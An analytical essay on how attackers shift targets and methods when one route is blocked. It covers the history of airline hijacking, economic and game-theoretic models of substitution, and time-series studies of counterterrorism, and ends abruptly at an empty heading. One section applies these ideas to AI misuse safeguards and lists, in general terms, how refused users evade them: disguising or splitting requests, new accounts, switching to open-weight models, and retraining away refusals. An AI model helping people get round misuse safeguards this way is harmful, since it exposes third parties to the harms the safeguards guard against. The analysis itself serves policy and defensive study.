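# Attack substitution and displacement: evidence from counterterrorism and what it implies for AI misuse safeguards

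## What displacement means and how airline hijacking raised the question

Displacement is an attacker's shift to another target, method, place, time or tool after the first choice becomes harder. Criminologists use this term, while economists call it substitution. If a protective measure sends attackers elsewhere, it prevents less harm than the fall in attacks on the protected target suggests. Researchers who study burglary and terrorism have argued about displacement for decades, and AI companies now face a version of the problem when they block harmful uses of their models. Much of the argument goes back to the hijacking of American airliners around 1970 and the airport checkpoints that followed.

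### The hijacking wave and the checkpoints of 1973

Hijackers struck US commercial flights only nine times between 1961 and 1967, according to Oxford University Press's *D.B. Cooper, Martin McNally, and the Golden Age of Skyjacking* (2023). The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Aviation Security* describes a wave of hijackings that began in February 1968, when a fugitive forced a DC-8 to fly to Cuba, and lasted through 1972. Oxford University Press gives 134 US hijackings for those five years, while Scientific American gives 137 attempted or successful ones on flights from US airports and 326 worldwide. Most of the early hijackers wanted to go to Cuba, and they faced very little security. As late as 1972, a traveler could walk from the curb to the gate without showing a boarding pass, as the journalist Koerner recalls in *The Year of the Skyjacker*.

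The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US air travel, began with a measure that most passengers would not notice. Its chief psychologist, John Dailey, studied more than seventy past hijackings and wrote a short checklist of suspicious behavior at the ticket counter. In a 1969 trial on Eastern Air Lines, as Koerner (2013) recounts in *There Is No Way to Tell a Hijacker by Looking At Him*, the checklist selected 1,268 of 226,000 passengers for screening with a metal detector, and 24 of those were arrested on weapons or narcotics charges. Airlines began adopting the scheme voluntarily that autumn, but it depended on busy ticket agents paying attention. In June 1970, two overwhelmed agents in Phoenix, whose only metal detector was broken, glanced at Arthur Barkley and gave him a boarding pass. He was carrying a pistol, a razor and a can of gasoline. He demanded $100 million,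 and a series of new hijackings followed his.

Governments then adopted six major measures between October 1970 and February 1973, according to *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005). Cuba made hijacking a crime. An FAA rule of early 1972 told airlines to screen every passenger, although a check against the behavioral profile was enough to comply, according to the text reproduced by the National Academies. The violence still got worse. In October 1972, four hijackers bound for Cuba killed a ticket agent. In November, three men seized Southern Airways Flight 49 and threatened to crash it into a nuclear reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. CFR Education directly links that hijacking to the emergency rule the FAA issued on December 5, which required airlines to screen every passenger and every carry-on bag from January 5, 1973. Within a month, the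 United States and Cuba had also agreed to return or prosecute hijackers, and the FAA had required police officers at every checkpoint.

Hijackings of flights from US airports fell from a peak of 39 in 1969 to two in 1973, according to data from Dugan and colleagues. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (1983) reports that US airlines suffered about 27 hijackings a year in the five years before universal screening and about seven a year in the decade after it. Those figures don't show whether would-be hijackers gave up or turned to something else, which is the question economists asked.

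### The forms of displacement

*Defining Displacement*, a guide for police analysts from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, lists five forms of displacement. Offenders may change their target, tactics, location, timing or type of offense.

In the clearest hijacking example of a changed target, the hijackers switched airlines within a single day. On September 6, 1970, the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine (PFLP), a small guerrilla group, sent four people to Amsterdam to seize an El Al flight to New York. The PBS documentary *Hijacked!* (2006) recounts that El Al's security staff noticed that two of them held Senegalese passports with consecutive numbers, and the captain refused to carry the pair. They bought first-class tickets on a Pan Am flight instead. The Pan Am captain searched them by hand, missed the pistols and the grenade in their underclothes, and took off. El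 Al's precautions worked for its own flight, where the two remaining hijackers failed. But the two it had turned away took Pan Am's jet to Cairo, where it blew up moments after everyone had escaped.

Changes of method are harder to attribute to a defense, because a new method that appears after a new defense may have other causes. Metal detectors find guns but not gasoline in a plastic bottle. The Federal Aviation Administration reported that hijackers used real or pretended flammable liquid in every successful hijacking of a US aircraft to Cuba between August 1980 and the end of 1982. Barkley had already brought gasoline aboard in 1970, so this looks like displacement to an old weapon that became relatively more attractive once guns were hard to smuggle. The parachute hijackings are a more doubtful case. Koerner suggests that hijackers began parachuting from planes because an FBI sniper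 had killed one of them, Richard Obergfell, on the tarmac in the summer of 1971. But in Koerner's own account, the first man to try a parachute, Paul Cini, had the idea in September 1970, before Obergfell's death.

Attackers who change location are usually thought to look for the weakest entrance to the same system. Air France Flight 139 left Tel Aviv for Paris on June 27, 1976, and stopped at Athens. Four hijackers from a connecting Bahrain flight boarded there with handguns and grenades, so they could attack a flight out of Israel without boarding in Israel. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Entebbe* (2010), nobody was on duty at the metal detector in Athens, and the official at the X-ray machine was not watching the screen.

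Displacement in time means moving an attack to a different time, such as after a temporary security measure ends. In August 1982, after a bomb exploded on one Pan Am jet and a maintenance worker found another on a second, the FAA ordered extra precautions in selected areas for a limited period. A bomber could have waited for that period to end. A change of offense means leaving hijacking for some other crime. The economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler found that kidnappings and other hostage-taking rose after the metal detectors were introduced, as Bocchino reports in *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources*.

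The perpetrator can change too. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing calls this offender replacement and reserves the word "displacement" for changes that the same offenders make. In November 1971 a man known as D.B. Cooper jumped from a Northwest Orient jet with $200,000 in ransom money and vanished. Five more parachute hijackers followed in the first half of 1972. Four of them survived their jumps and were soon in custody, and the FBI found the fifth, Martin McNally, after nearly a week, but others could still use the method after each arrest. These hijackers were perhaps imitating Cooper more than replacing one another, but the result for airlines was much the same.

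A protective measure can also reduce attacks on targets it does not cover, an effect called diffusion of benefits. Eastern Air Lines began using Dailey's checklist in the autumn of 1969 and four more airlines joined only during 1970, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, yet hijackings across American airspace dropped to one in January 1970 and one in February. Koerner also reports that cleaners began to find guns and knives in the potted plants outside terminals, possibly dropped by people who had read the notices about electronic screening. If some of those people were about to board airlines that had no detectors, the screening protected those airlines too. Two months with few hijackings are weak evidence, though, and word was also getting back that Cuba put hijackers in brutal prisons, which would have reduced hijackings with or without the checklist.

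Finally, some attacks are what economists call complements, meaning that a defense against one also reduces the other. In September 1970 the PFLP took three hijacked airliners to a desert airstrip in Jordan and later blew up the empty planes. The demolition depended on the hijacking, so a checkpoint that kept the hijackers off the planes would have prevented both.

### Why fewer hijackings need not mean less harm

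Suppose a measure prevents 100 crimes in the area it covers, but 50 more then take place nearby. The net gain is 50, half of what the local figures show, as in a similar example from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing. The seriousness of the new crimes also matters. If each does half the harm of an old one, three quarters of the benefit remains. If each does twice the harm, the measure has achieved nothing, and at three times the harm it has made things worse. The Center calls the less harmful case benign displacement and the more harmful case malign displacement. Crime can also decrease in nearby areas, which is called diffusion of benefits, and the local figures then understate what the measure achieved.

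A count of hijackings cannot show whether would-be hijackers turned to other kinds of attack after 1973, because it includes only hijackings. In September 1974 a bomb killed all 88 people aboard a US airliner flying from Tel Aviv to New York, and in December 1975 a bomb in a luggage locker at New York's LaGuardia Airport killed 11. The bombers may not have been people whom checkpoints had stopped from hijacking planes, but the hijacking count would be just as low if they had been.

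The checkpoints also changed what counted as an attempt. The FAA data that Dugan and colleagues use include a hijacker only if he got past the airline's security gate, so a man caught at the ticket counter is left out. Some of the fall in recorded attempts could therefore come from catching people earlier. The FAA did try to list separately the hijackings and related crimes that screening seemed to have prevented, and the list had reached 104 by the end of 1982. One entry concerns a man whose suitcase appeared on the X-ray screen to contain bomb components. When the supervisor turned to call the police, the man picked up his bags and walked out of the terminal, and a search failed to find him. He did not attack a plane at that airport that day, but whether he should count as a prevented attack depends on what he did afterward.

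The timing of the fall in hijackings also doesn't separate the effect of metal detectors from that of police officers or the agreement with Cuba, because three of the six government measures took effect between January 5 and February 5, 1973. Hijackings from foreign airports were falling too, from 64 in 1970 to 14 in 1975. Similar equipment was spreading abroad at different dates in different countries, and it is hard to tell from the totals how much of that decline came from protection and how much from hijacking going out of fashion.

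### The same problem with AI models

An AI model that can explain chemistry, write software and draft a convincing letter can help a poisoner, a hacker or a fraudster. Misuse safeguards are measures meant to stop people from using a model for harm. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests. They also run filters, often smaller AI models, over what users type and what the main model produces. They monitor accounts for suspicious patterns and ban some users, and they may restrict the most capable models to customers whose identity they have checked.

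How many of these safeguards an attacker can get around depends on who runs the model. People can use a closed model, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, only through a service that its developer or a licensed host controls, so every request has to pass any checks the operator has set up. The developer of an open-weight model, such as those released by the Chinese company DeepSeek, publishes its parameters, the numbers that training produced, and anyone can download, run and change them. The developer can still train the model to refuse some requests, but users can retrain it until it stops refusing. They can also run it without filters, and the developer has no accounts to ban and cannot recall the copies.

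The harm at stake also depends on uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with an AI model than with the other means available to them. An experienced chemist may gain almost nothing from an answer that would save a beginner months. If a closed model could help a beginner enormously, refusing that help could matter a great deal when the alternatives are poor, but it would change little if the beginner could download an open-weight model that was nearly as good.

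Someone whom a model refuses has four options:

- evade the safeguard, for instance by disguising the purpose of the request, splitting it into harmless-looking pieces or opening a new account;
- switch to another model, whether a closed one with weaker checks or an open-weight one;
- take a route without AI, such as a textbook, a search engine, a ready-made hacking tool or a hired expert;
- quit.

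Each of these has a rough counterpart in airport security: the bottle of gasoline that no metal detector would register, the seats on Pan Am, the bomb in a locker, and the knife in the potted plant. One important difference is that the January 1973 rule bound all scheduled US airlines at once, whereas a company that adds a filter to its own model leaves every other model unchanged. In that respect, a single company's safeguard is closer to the patchy voluntary screening of 1969.

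An attacker can also combine the options. They might reword a request twice, move to an open-weight model, fill the gaps from a textbook and give up only if all of that fails. The company whose model refused first will usually have a record only up to the second rewording.

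## Economic theory: when a harder target sends attackers elsewhere

Economists treat attackers as people with limited means who choose among ways of using them. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, 2023) traces this approach to a few papers written between 1977 and 1983, including Landes's *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976*. Landes assumed that a potential hijacker compares what he can expect from seizing a plane with what he can expect from a legal life, given the chance that police will catch him, the chance of prison if they do, and the likely sentence. A checkpoint may stop him before he boards, which Landes called ex ante deterrence. Air marshals and extradition treaties make capture more likely once the hijacking has begun, which is ex post deterrence. Checkpoints also provide some ex post deterrence, because a crew that knows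 every passenger went through a metal detector is more likely to think a hijacker's bomb threat is a bluff.

In Landes's model, hijacking is the only crime available, so a potential hijacker gives up when the odds get worse. Enders and Sandler's model lets the attacker divide a budget among several kinds of attack.

### A budget for attacks

Suppose a group has 120 units of resources a year. A hijacking uses 10 units and a kidnapping 5, counting money, planning time and the members the group expects to lose. The group puts half its resources into each, so it carries out 6 hijackings and 12 kidnappings. Then checkpoints double the resources needed for a hijacking to 20 units.

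This has two effects. A kidnapping used to cost half as much as a hijacking and now costs a quarter as much, which gives the group a reason to kidnap more. Economists call this the substitution effect. But the old program of 6 hijackings and 12 kidnappings would now cost 180 units, and the group still has only 120. This loss of buying power pushes down the number of both kinds of attack, which is called the income effect.

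The model alone doesn't determine which effect is larger. If the group moves everything into kidnapping, it can carry out 24, twice as many as before. If it keeps spending half its resources on each, hijackings fall to 3 and kidnappings stay at 12, because the two effects cancel. If it cares so much about hijacking that it insists on 5 a year, it has 20 units left and kidnappings fall to 4, so the checkpoints reduce kidnappings even though they don't guard against them.

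The Slutsky equation, a standard result in microeconomics, separates the two effects. For a small rise in the cost of hijacking, the percentage change in kidnappings per one percent of extra cost is

σ − αη

Here σ is how strongly the group would shift toward kidnapping if it received enough extra resources to offset the loss, α is the share of its resources it spends on hijacking, and η is the percentage change in kidnappings when its total resources change by one percent. In the even-split case σ is 0.5, α is 0.5 and η is 1, so the result is zero. Kidnappings increase only when σ is larger than αη.

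Cutting the group's resources works differently because it leaves relative costs unchanged. If police seize a third of the 120 units and the group keeps its even split, it can carry out 4 hijackings and 8 kidnappings. This is why Sandler (2003), in *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism*, prefers measures that drain a group's resources to measures that guard one kind of target. Enders gave the same advice in the interview that Bocchino reported. But Bandyopadhyay and Sandler acknowledge that raids and assassinations can bring a group new recruits and sponsors, who rebuild its budget.

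Governments can also try to reduce the resources a group needs for peaceful activity, for instance by rewarding it for staying non-violent. This too has an income effect, because the group then has resources left over. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler note that terrorism could increase as a result.

### What makes one attack a substitute for another

How far a group will switch to another kind of attack depends largely on whether that attack gets it the same things as the first. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler consider hijackings and other hostage-takings close substitutes because both can produce ransom, prisoner releases and extensive media coverage. Switching is also easier when the two attacks use the same people and equipment. A group with guns and experienced negotiators can use them in an embassy as well as on a plane.

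But hijackers had different goals. Landes found that 96 percent of the offenders in 1969 were trying to reach Cuba, which they could not have done by kidnapping a businessman. By 1972 that share had fallen to 25 percent. After D.B. Cooper's jump, seventeen more hijackers demanded both a parachute and a ransom, and the ransoms averaged over $300,000. Hijackers who wanted money could have turned to other crimes. The same checkpoint might therefore have caused almost no switching among the hijackers of 1969 and rather more among those of 1972.

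Even a close substitute has a switching cost, which is the money, time and skill an attacker needs to move to it, plus the added risk. A hijacker can hold his hostages in the plane, but if he switches to kidnapping, he needs a house that nobody will search for weeks. Let V be the value of the next best option and s the switching cost. The attacker switches only if V − s exceeds both what he can still expect from the protected target and what he gets by quitting.

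Switching to another kind of attack tends to get easier once one group has done it. Sandler observes that news coverage let terrorists copy one another's ways around metal detectors, such as plastic guns. A security measure could therefore cause little displacement in its first year and much more by its fifth.

Some attacks are complements rather than substitutes. Enders and Sandler (1995), in *Terrorism*, use models of this kind to identify both possibilities. Sandler's example of complements is the anthrax letters mailed in the United States soon after September 11, 2001. He regards them as a complement to the hijackings because each made the other more frightening, although different people were surely responsible. If the hijackings had failed, the letters would have had less effect, and their sender would have had less reason to mail them.

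### How much of the gain survives

A formula puts these possibilities together. Suppose a measure prevents N attacks at the protected target, each of which would have done an expected harm h. The gross gain is Nh. Now let d be the displaced share, the number of replacement attacks for each attack prevented, and let r be the relative harm, the expected harm of a replacement divided by that of the attack it replaces. There are dN replacements and each does harm rh, so the harm averted is

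Nh − (dN)(rh) = Nh(1 − dr)

If d is 0.6 and r is 0.5, dr is 0.3 and the measure keeps 70 percent of its gross gain. If every prevented attack leads to one equally harmful replacement, d and r are both 1 and the net gain is zero. If d is 1 and r is 1.5, the net gain is −0.5Nh, so total harm rises by half the size of the gross gain. Diffusion of benefits makes d negative.

Relative harm has to account for failed attacks. If hijackings succeed 80 percent of the time and do 10 units of harm when they succeed, while the replacement succeeds 40 percent of the time and does 20 units, both have an expected harm of 8. So r is 1, even though a successful replacement does twice as much harm. The formula counts only the attacks that a measure prevents, so if some attackers keep trying the hardened target and fail more often, that benefit has to be added separately.

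An obstacle can lead attackers to attack more often, making d greater than 1, because the resources they no longer spend on one kind of attack can cover a larger number of less demanding ones. When the group in the example gave up all 6 hijackings, it freed 60 units, enough for 12 extra kidnappings, so d was 2. Threats and hoaxes take even fewer resources, since a bomb hoax requires little more than a phone call. Sandler, Enders and Cauley (1990), in *UN Conventions, Technology and Retaliation in the Fight against Terrorism*, found that some time after the United States bombed Libya in 1986, attacks that used up resources declined while threats and hoaxes increased. If five hoaxes replace each attack and each hoax does a fiftieth of the attack's harm, d is 5 but dr is only 0.1, so 90 percent of the gain remains.

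More serious replacements can also outnumber the attacks they replace. Sandler cites his 1993 estimate with Enders that metal detectors were associated with 14 fewer hijackings per quarter, but almost 12 more hostage-takings of other kinds and 7 more assassinations. If every one of those extra attacks was a replacement, d was about 1.4. The detectors would then have produced no net reduction in harm if the average replacement was about three quarters as harmful as a hijacking.

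Total harm usually rises only when attackers want something other than harm. A group that already does as much damage as its resources allow could have chosen the replacement attacks before the measure and didn't, so those attacks can't do more total damage than the ones it gave up, and dr is never more than 1. Groups that want ransom, publicity or the release of prisoners may do more harm after the measure, because the next best way to get those things may kill more people. Kidnappings in the 1970s did cause more casualties than hijackings, according to Bandyopadhyay and Sandler. Total harm could also rise if a checkpoint forced a group to look for alternatives and it found a deadlier method it had overlooked.

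### Where to spend when the attacker is watching

Game theorists ask what a defender should do when it knows the attacker will respond. Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson (2007), in *Choosing What to Protect*, analyze a defender who divides protection among several locations and an attacker who sees the division and attacks one of them. Bier (2005) had earlier explained the model for non-specialists under the same title. Each target has a value to the attacker and a possibly different value to the defender, and spending on a target lowers the chance that an attack on it will succeed. The attacker multiplies each target's value by the chance of success and chooses the target with the highest result. The defender has to guess what the attacker values.

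Suppose an attacker can choose between a port and a stadium, with a 50 percent chance of success at either. A successful attack on the port is worth 10 to the attacker and causes the defender a loss of 10. A successful attack on the stadium is worth only 6 to the attacker but causes the defender a loss of 20. The attacker can expect 5 from the port and 3 from the stadium, so he attacks the port, and the defender's expected loss is 5. If the defender cuts the chance of success at the port to 20 percent, the attacker can expect only 2 there, so he attacks the stadium instead and the defender's expected loss doubles to 10. The defender would have done better to cut the chance only to 35 percent, where the attacker still prefers the port and the expected loss is 3.5.

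In Bier's phrase, a target can be "too secure." In the full game the defender doesn't know the attacker's values, so extra protection at the port raises the probability of an attack on the stadium without making it certain. A defender may still do better to leave a minor target weak, even if strengthening it would be free. This result depends on the attacker and defender valuing the targets differently. Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2006), in *Defending Critical Infrastructure*, advise planners to assume a fully informed terrorist group that does as much damage as it can to whatever infrastructure it attacks. That assumption is cautious in most respects, but if the group also chose its targets to maximize damage, hardening one of them could never backfire.

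In the basic version of Bier's model, the attacker always attacks something, so the model can't show deterrence and in effect assumes that d is 1. She then adds an opportunity cost, K, for what the attacker gives up or risks by attacking at all, including the resources he uses and the retaliation he may face. He attacks only if the best target offers more than K, so protection can deter some attackers as well as redirect others. Raising K from near zero makes protection more valuable, because more attackers are near the point of giving up, but when K is already high, few people would attack anyway and further protection has little effect.

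The number of targets matters just as much. If a defender has a thousand equally valuable bridges and no idea which one an attacker prefers, each bridge has a one-in-a-thousand chance of needing its guards, but the guards for each bridge still cost the same. With enough bridges, the best policy is to guard none of them. Bier concludes that the defender should protect the few targets that stand out, or make attacks harder in general, for example through intelligence work. *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell 2007) also analyzes spending on intelligence, border defense and counterterrorist operations, which protect every site at once if they succeed.

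The outcome is worse when each target has its own defender. Sandler illustrates this with two countries that face the same terrorists. A country that increases its deterrence gains 6, but doing so also lowers each country's payoff by 4, partly because attacks move abroad. If only one acts, it comes out 2 ahead and the other loses 4. Each country is better off acting whatever the other does, but if both act, each loses 2, which is worse than if neither had acted. Bier describes the same kind of race between building owners. If an expensive technology made towers of more than 100 stories invulnerable and terrorists turned to 99-story towers instead, the owners of the tallest buildings would gain a great deal but the public would gain almost nothing.

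Defenders overspend in these examples because each one suffers the losses at its own target. But if an AI company's model helps a poisoner, most of the harm falls on other people, so the company may spend too little on safeguards even though each safeguard pushes some misuse onto its competitors.

### Visible and hidden protection

Displacement requires that attackers can tell protected targets from unprotected ones. They can do so when they see a guard at the door or a metal detector. When protection is hidden, they don't know which targets have it, so it can make every target that might be protected less appealing.

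Air marshals are a good example. Landes reports that about 1,200 of them were flying on selected US flights at the program's peak in the early 1970s. Suppose there are marshals on one flight in ten. A hijacker values success at 10, has an even chance of it on an unguarded flight and none on a guarded one, and will give up if his expected value is below 4.8. If the marshals wear uniforms, he can avoid their flights, so his expected value is still 5 and he goes ahead. If the same number of marshals wear ordinary clothes, he has a one-in-ten chance of choosing a guarded flight, so his expected value falls to 4.5 and he gives up.

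Hijackers have to know that the marshal program exists, or it will catch people without deterring them. Secrecy about which flights have marshals only stops displacement from one flight to another, so someone who gives up on planes can still turn to kidnapping. Researchers have tested the idea of hidden protection with concealed tracking devices in cars.

Bier and colleagues reach a seemingly opposite conclusion, that the defender does better to make its protection public. They argue that a defender who moves first and publicly can always use the allocation it would have chosen in secret, so publicity can't leave it worse off and may let it steer attackers toward less damaging targets. But this assumes that the defender can divide protection as finely as it likes and that the first dollar spent on a target does the most good. One air marshal can't be divided among ten flights, for example,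 and Bier accepts that secrecy can be better in such cases. She also mentions computer "honey pots," machines that contain nothing valuable and are meant to deceive hackers about where the valuable data is.

AI companies use both visible and hidden protections. A refusal is visible, so the user learns at once that this model will not help. Account monitoring is hidden, and a user who knows about it can't be sure which requests will attract attention.

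### The offender with few options

Many criminologists start from a narrower picture of the offender. A burglar knows certain streets, certain kinds of window and one or two people who will buy what he steals. If the houses on those streets get better locks, he doesn't consider every other crime that would earn the same money. Robbing a bank would take nerve and accomplices he doesn't have, fraud would take skills he has never learned, and there are some crimes he is unwilling to commit. On this account, much crime happens because an easy opportunity came up, and removing the opportunity often prevents the crime.

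The criminologists' view is still a theory of choice, and Dugan and colleagues, who are criminologists, also tested a rational-choice model of hijacking. In the economists' terms, criminologists claim that switching costs are usually high and σ is usually small. The dispute doesn't depend on whether offenders are sane, either. Landes found that 15 of the 60 hijackers caught before 1973 ended up in mental institutions, compared with 2 of the 12 caught from 1973 to 1976. If checkpoints had deterred only sane hijackers, that share should have risen rather than fallen. Twelve people are too few to prove much, but the figures don't support the idea that disturbed hijackers ignored the new risks.

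An offender who doesn't switch may not quit either. Sandler argues that measures that only lower the chance of success don't influence suicide attackers, because these attackers have already committed to one extreme choice. In that case displacement and N are both zero, and the only benefit comes from the attacks that fail.

The criminologists' account seems to fit individuals better than organizations. A group can recruit people with the skills it lacks, and Sandler describes terrorist networks that train together and exchange weapons and operatives. But an organization also has a cause to serve, which rules out some attacks. For example, separatists who claim to speak for a region can't bomb its markets without losing the support of the people they depend on.

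The two accounts lead to different expectations about what should happen after a target becomes harder to attack.

| What to look for | If attackers reallocate a budget | If most offenders have few options |
|---|---|---|
| Displaced share (d) | Often substantial, and above 1 where replacements are cheap | Well below 1, and sometimes negative |
| Form of the replacements | Any attack that brings similar rewards, even if the method is quite different | Small variations on the old method, usually close by |
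| Unprotected targets nearby | More attacks | About as many attacks as before, or fewer |
| Later years | More switching as new methods spread | Little change, because those who stopped have mostly stopped for good |

A fall in attacks on the protected target is consistent with both columns, so it doesn't show which is right. Each could also be right about different attackers. The fugitive who wanted a ride to Cuba had few substitutes for a plane, whereas the PFLP had a budget, several trained teams and a political aim that it could pursue in many ways.

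The criminologists' case for expecting little displacement depends on switching being difficult. A burglar who turns to fraud has to learn new skills, but someone refused by one chatbot can type the same question into another. Even an offender with very limited skills could do that, though it would only help him if the second model were good enough.

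## Time-series studies of terrorist incidents

Economists first tested for substitution by counting attacks over time. If hijackers turned to kidnapping once airports had metal detectors, hijackings should have dropped in early 1973 and kidnappings should have risen at around the same time. Both happened, but it is harder to establish how much the drop in hijackings contributed to the rise in kidnappings, and the earliest study of the detectors didn't examine the link.

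### How many hijackings screening prevented

Landes studied the 143 hijackings and attempted hijackings of US aircraft between 1961 and 1976. He related the number in each quarter to the chance of capture, the chance of prison after capture, and the usual sentence at the time. About half of the quarters had no hijackings, so he had to estimate these risks for those quarters. As a check, he also measured the number of days, and the number of flights, between one hijacking and the next. He found with both methods that hijackings became rarer as the risks rose.

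To see what compulsory screening had added, he fitted this relationship to the years before 1973 and projected it forward to the autumn of 1976. The projection assumed that compulsory screening had never started and that the chance of capture had stayed at its 1972 level of 81 percent. It gave between 52 and 71 hijackings, whereas only 11 took place. Landes therefore credited the new conditions with preventing 41 to 60 hijackings, or about three or four a quarter. (His conclusion gives the upper figure as 67, but only 60 fits his own calculation of costs.)

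Screening added about $194 million to security costs over those years, in 1974 dollars, after Landes subtracted what the government saved on air marshals and similar staff. That comes to between $3.24 million and $4.74 million per hijacking prevented, if the whole reduction was due to screening. It may not have been, because the agreement with Cuba took effect in February 1973. When Landes attributed the entire effect of a higher risk of capture after boarding to the agreement, the cost of screening rose to as much as $9.25 million per hijacking prevented. None of these figures include passengers' time in line. By his calculation, screening was worth its 26 cents per passenger only if the average passenger would have found being hijacked as bad as losing between $77,000 and $219,000.

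To test whether hijacking was a fad that was ending anyway, Landes added hijackings in other countries to his model as a measure of how fashionable the crime was worldwide. He estimated that halving this measure between 1968 and 1972 would have cut US hijackings by at most 19 percent, while raising the chance of capture from 45 to 80 percent would have cut them by at least 55 percent. If hijacking had been fading everywhere while the risks to hijackers in the United States happened to rise, those risks should also have predicted hijackings elsewhere, but he found that they did not.

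Landes's second test also has some bearing on displacement, although he did not present it that way. If tougher treatment in the United States had pushed hijackers onto foreign flights, foreign hijackings should have increased as the risks hijackers faced in the US increased, but he found no significant sign of this. The evidence is weak because other countries were tightening their own security at the same time, which could have hidden the effect.

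Landes counted only hijackings, so his cost figures leave out any displacement. If half the harm came back in other forms (dr = 0.5), each $3.24 million prevented only half a hijacking's worth of harm, and preventing a full hijacking's worth cost $6.48 million. If dr was 1, the airlines and the government paid to change the kind of attack without reducing the total harm.

### Two ways to read a series

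Intervention analysis tests whether a series changes level when a policy starts. Hays (2024), in *Time Series Analysis*, uses metal detectors as an example and gives a simple version of the model:

y_t = a₀ + a₁y_{t−1} + c₀I_t + ε_t

Here y_t is the number of hijackings in quarter t, and y_{t−1} is the number in the previous quarter. The constant a₀ helps set the usual level, and a₁ measures how much of one quarter's activity carries over to the next. I_t is 0 before the detectors are introduced and 1 from then on, c₀ is their immediate effect, and ε_t is the random error.

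Suppose a₁ is 0.5 and c₀ is −6. Hijackings fall by 6 in the first quarter. In the second quarter they are 9 below the old level, because half of the first quarter's fall carries over. The change from the old level approaches c₀/(1 − a₁), or −12 hijackings a quarter. For a one-time event such as an air raid, the analyst can set I_t to 1 in a single quarter and 0 in all the others, and any effect then fades over the following quarters.

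A vector autoregression models several series together. Each series has its own equation, which includes the recent past of all the series, so last quarter's hijackings can help predict this quarter's kidnappings. Suppose the model adds an equation for kidnappings to the hijacking equation above. The detectors directly add 2 kidnappings a quarter. Each extra kidnapping leads to 0.2 more in the next quarter, as does each prevented hijacking. Once both series have settled, there are 12 fewer hijackings and 5.5 more kidnappings a quarter, so the displaced share is about 0.46. An analyst who looked only at the first quarter would have seen 6 fewer hijackings and 2 more kidnappings, and estimated the share at 0.33.

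Economists read two kinds of attack as substitutes if a policy lowers one series and raises the other, and as complements if it lowers both. Both methods compare what happened with what the model predicts would have happened without the policy. They don't observe anyone switching between kinds of attack, so their findings are only as reliable as that prediction.

### Metal detectors and the "1-1" claim

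Jon Cauley and Eric Im used intervention analysis in 1988 to study other terrorist incidents alongside hijackings, which Landes had not done. Cauley then wrote two papers with Enders and Sandler. One, *Assessing the impact of terrorist‐thwarting policies* (1990), examined four policies the United States adopted between January 1973 and April 1986 and judged metal detectors the most successful. In the other, they found that the detectors had reduced hijackings but that other hostage-takings had increased. They found no effect from international agreements against terrorism.

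The fullest study, *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993), combined vector autoregression with intervention analysis, using quarterly data from 1968 to 1988. It evaluated six policies, including the metal detectors, the fortification of US embassies, and President Reagan's "get tough" policy, which produced two laws in 1984 and an air raid on Libya in 1986. The attack series covered hijackings, kidnappings, assassinations, incidents involving diplomats, and barricade missions, in which attackers seize a building and hold the people inside.

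The detectors reduced hijackings and incidents involving diplomats, while barricade missions, kidnappings and assassinations increased. The drop in incidents involving diplomats is odd because the detectors were at airports. Attackers who fly to another country to reach an embassy have to get their guns onto the plane, so some attacks on diplomats may be complements of hijacking. It is also possible that something else changed for diplomats in 1973 and that the estimated effect of the detectors includes the effect of that change.

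This study is probably the source of a much simpler claim. Bocchino, writing for the University of Alabama, reported that Enders had found "a 1-1 substitution" from hijackings into other complex attacks such as kidnappings, and that the detectors had changed the number of hijackings but not the total number of terrorist incidents.

The estimates that Sandler cited from the 1993 paper only partly support the "1-1" claim. If only the extra hostage-takings, almost 12 a quarter, count as replacements for the 14 missing hijackings, the displaced share is about 0.86, and "1-1" is a fair rounding. Counting the 7 extra assassinations as well raises the share to about 1.4 and means that these kinds of attack rose by about 5 a quarter in total. The fall in diplomatic incidents would offset some of that increase, but the series can't simply be added together, because an attack on a diplomat may also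 be an assassination or a kidnapping.

The figure of 14 also looks high next to Landes's counts. His counts of US and foreign hijackings add up to about 15 a quarter from 1968 to 1972 and between 4 and 5 afterward, a fall of about 10. The two studies used different data and covered different years, so the figures need not match. But a reduction of 14 implies that without the detectors there would have been even more hijackings than during the wave. If the real reduction was 10, the same 19 extra attacks would imply a displaced share of nearly 2. A policymaker using these numbers would have to allow for a displaced share anywhere from a little under 1 to nearly 2.

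### Embassies and the raid on Libya

The embassy results concern the same victims, whereas hijackers and kidnappers may have been different people. The United States began fortifying its embassies in 1976 and upgraded them again from 1985. Enders and Sandler found that, in the long run, fortification led to fewer barricade missions and more assassinations. Bocchino explains that terrorists who found the buildings harder to attack instead attacked staff outside the grounds.

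Enders and colleagues also found that spending to secure US embassies had the intended effect but put diplomats from other countries at somewhat greater risk. The United States therefore received all the benefit of this spending while other countries bore some of the added risk, as in Sandler's example of deterrence that pushes attacks abroad.

According to the NSF, the US agency that funds basic research, Sandler concluded that attacking people instead of facilities may have meant fewer incidents but greater harm to people. Hostages in a besieged embassy often survive, whereas a successful assassination always kills someone. In the terms used earlier, d was below 1 and r was above 1.

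On April 15, 1986, American planes bombed Libya to retaliate for terrorism and deter more of it. Enders and colleagues found that attacks on US and British targets then increased for a time. Some of the planes had flown from bases in Britain, which may explain why British targets were included. A lull followed, during which threats and hoaxes replaced more demanding attacks, but Sandler and colleagues concluded that the raid had not curbed terrorism. In 1993, Enders and Sandler found that neither the raid nor the laws of 1984 had a noticeable long-term effect on attacks against US interests.

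If terrorist groups brought forward attacks they had already planned, we would expect a surge and then a lull, and the main displacement would have been in time. According to Bocchino, Enders and Sandler describe terrorism as cyclical because groups use up their weapons, money and members in active periods and need quiet ones to rebuild. An analyst would have concluded that the raid backfired if the count stopped in the summer of 1986, but might have concluded that it worked if the count began a few months later.

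### The map of attacks after September 11

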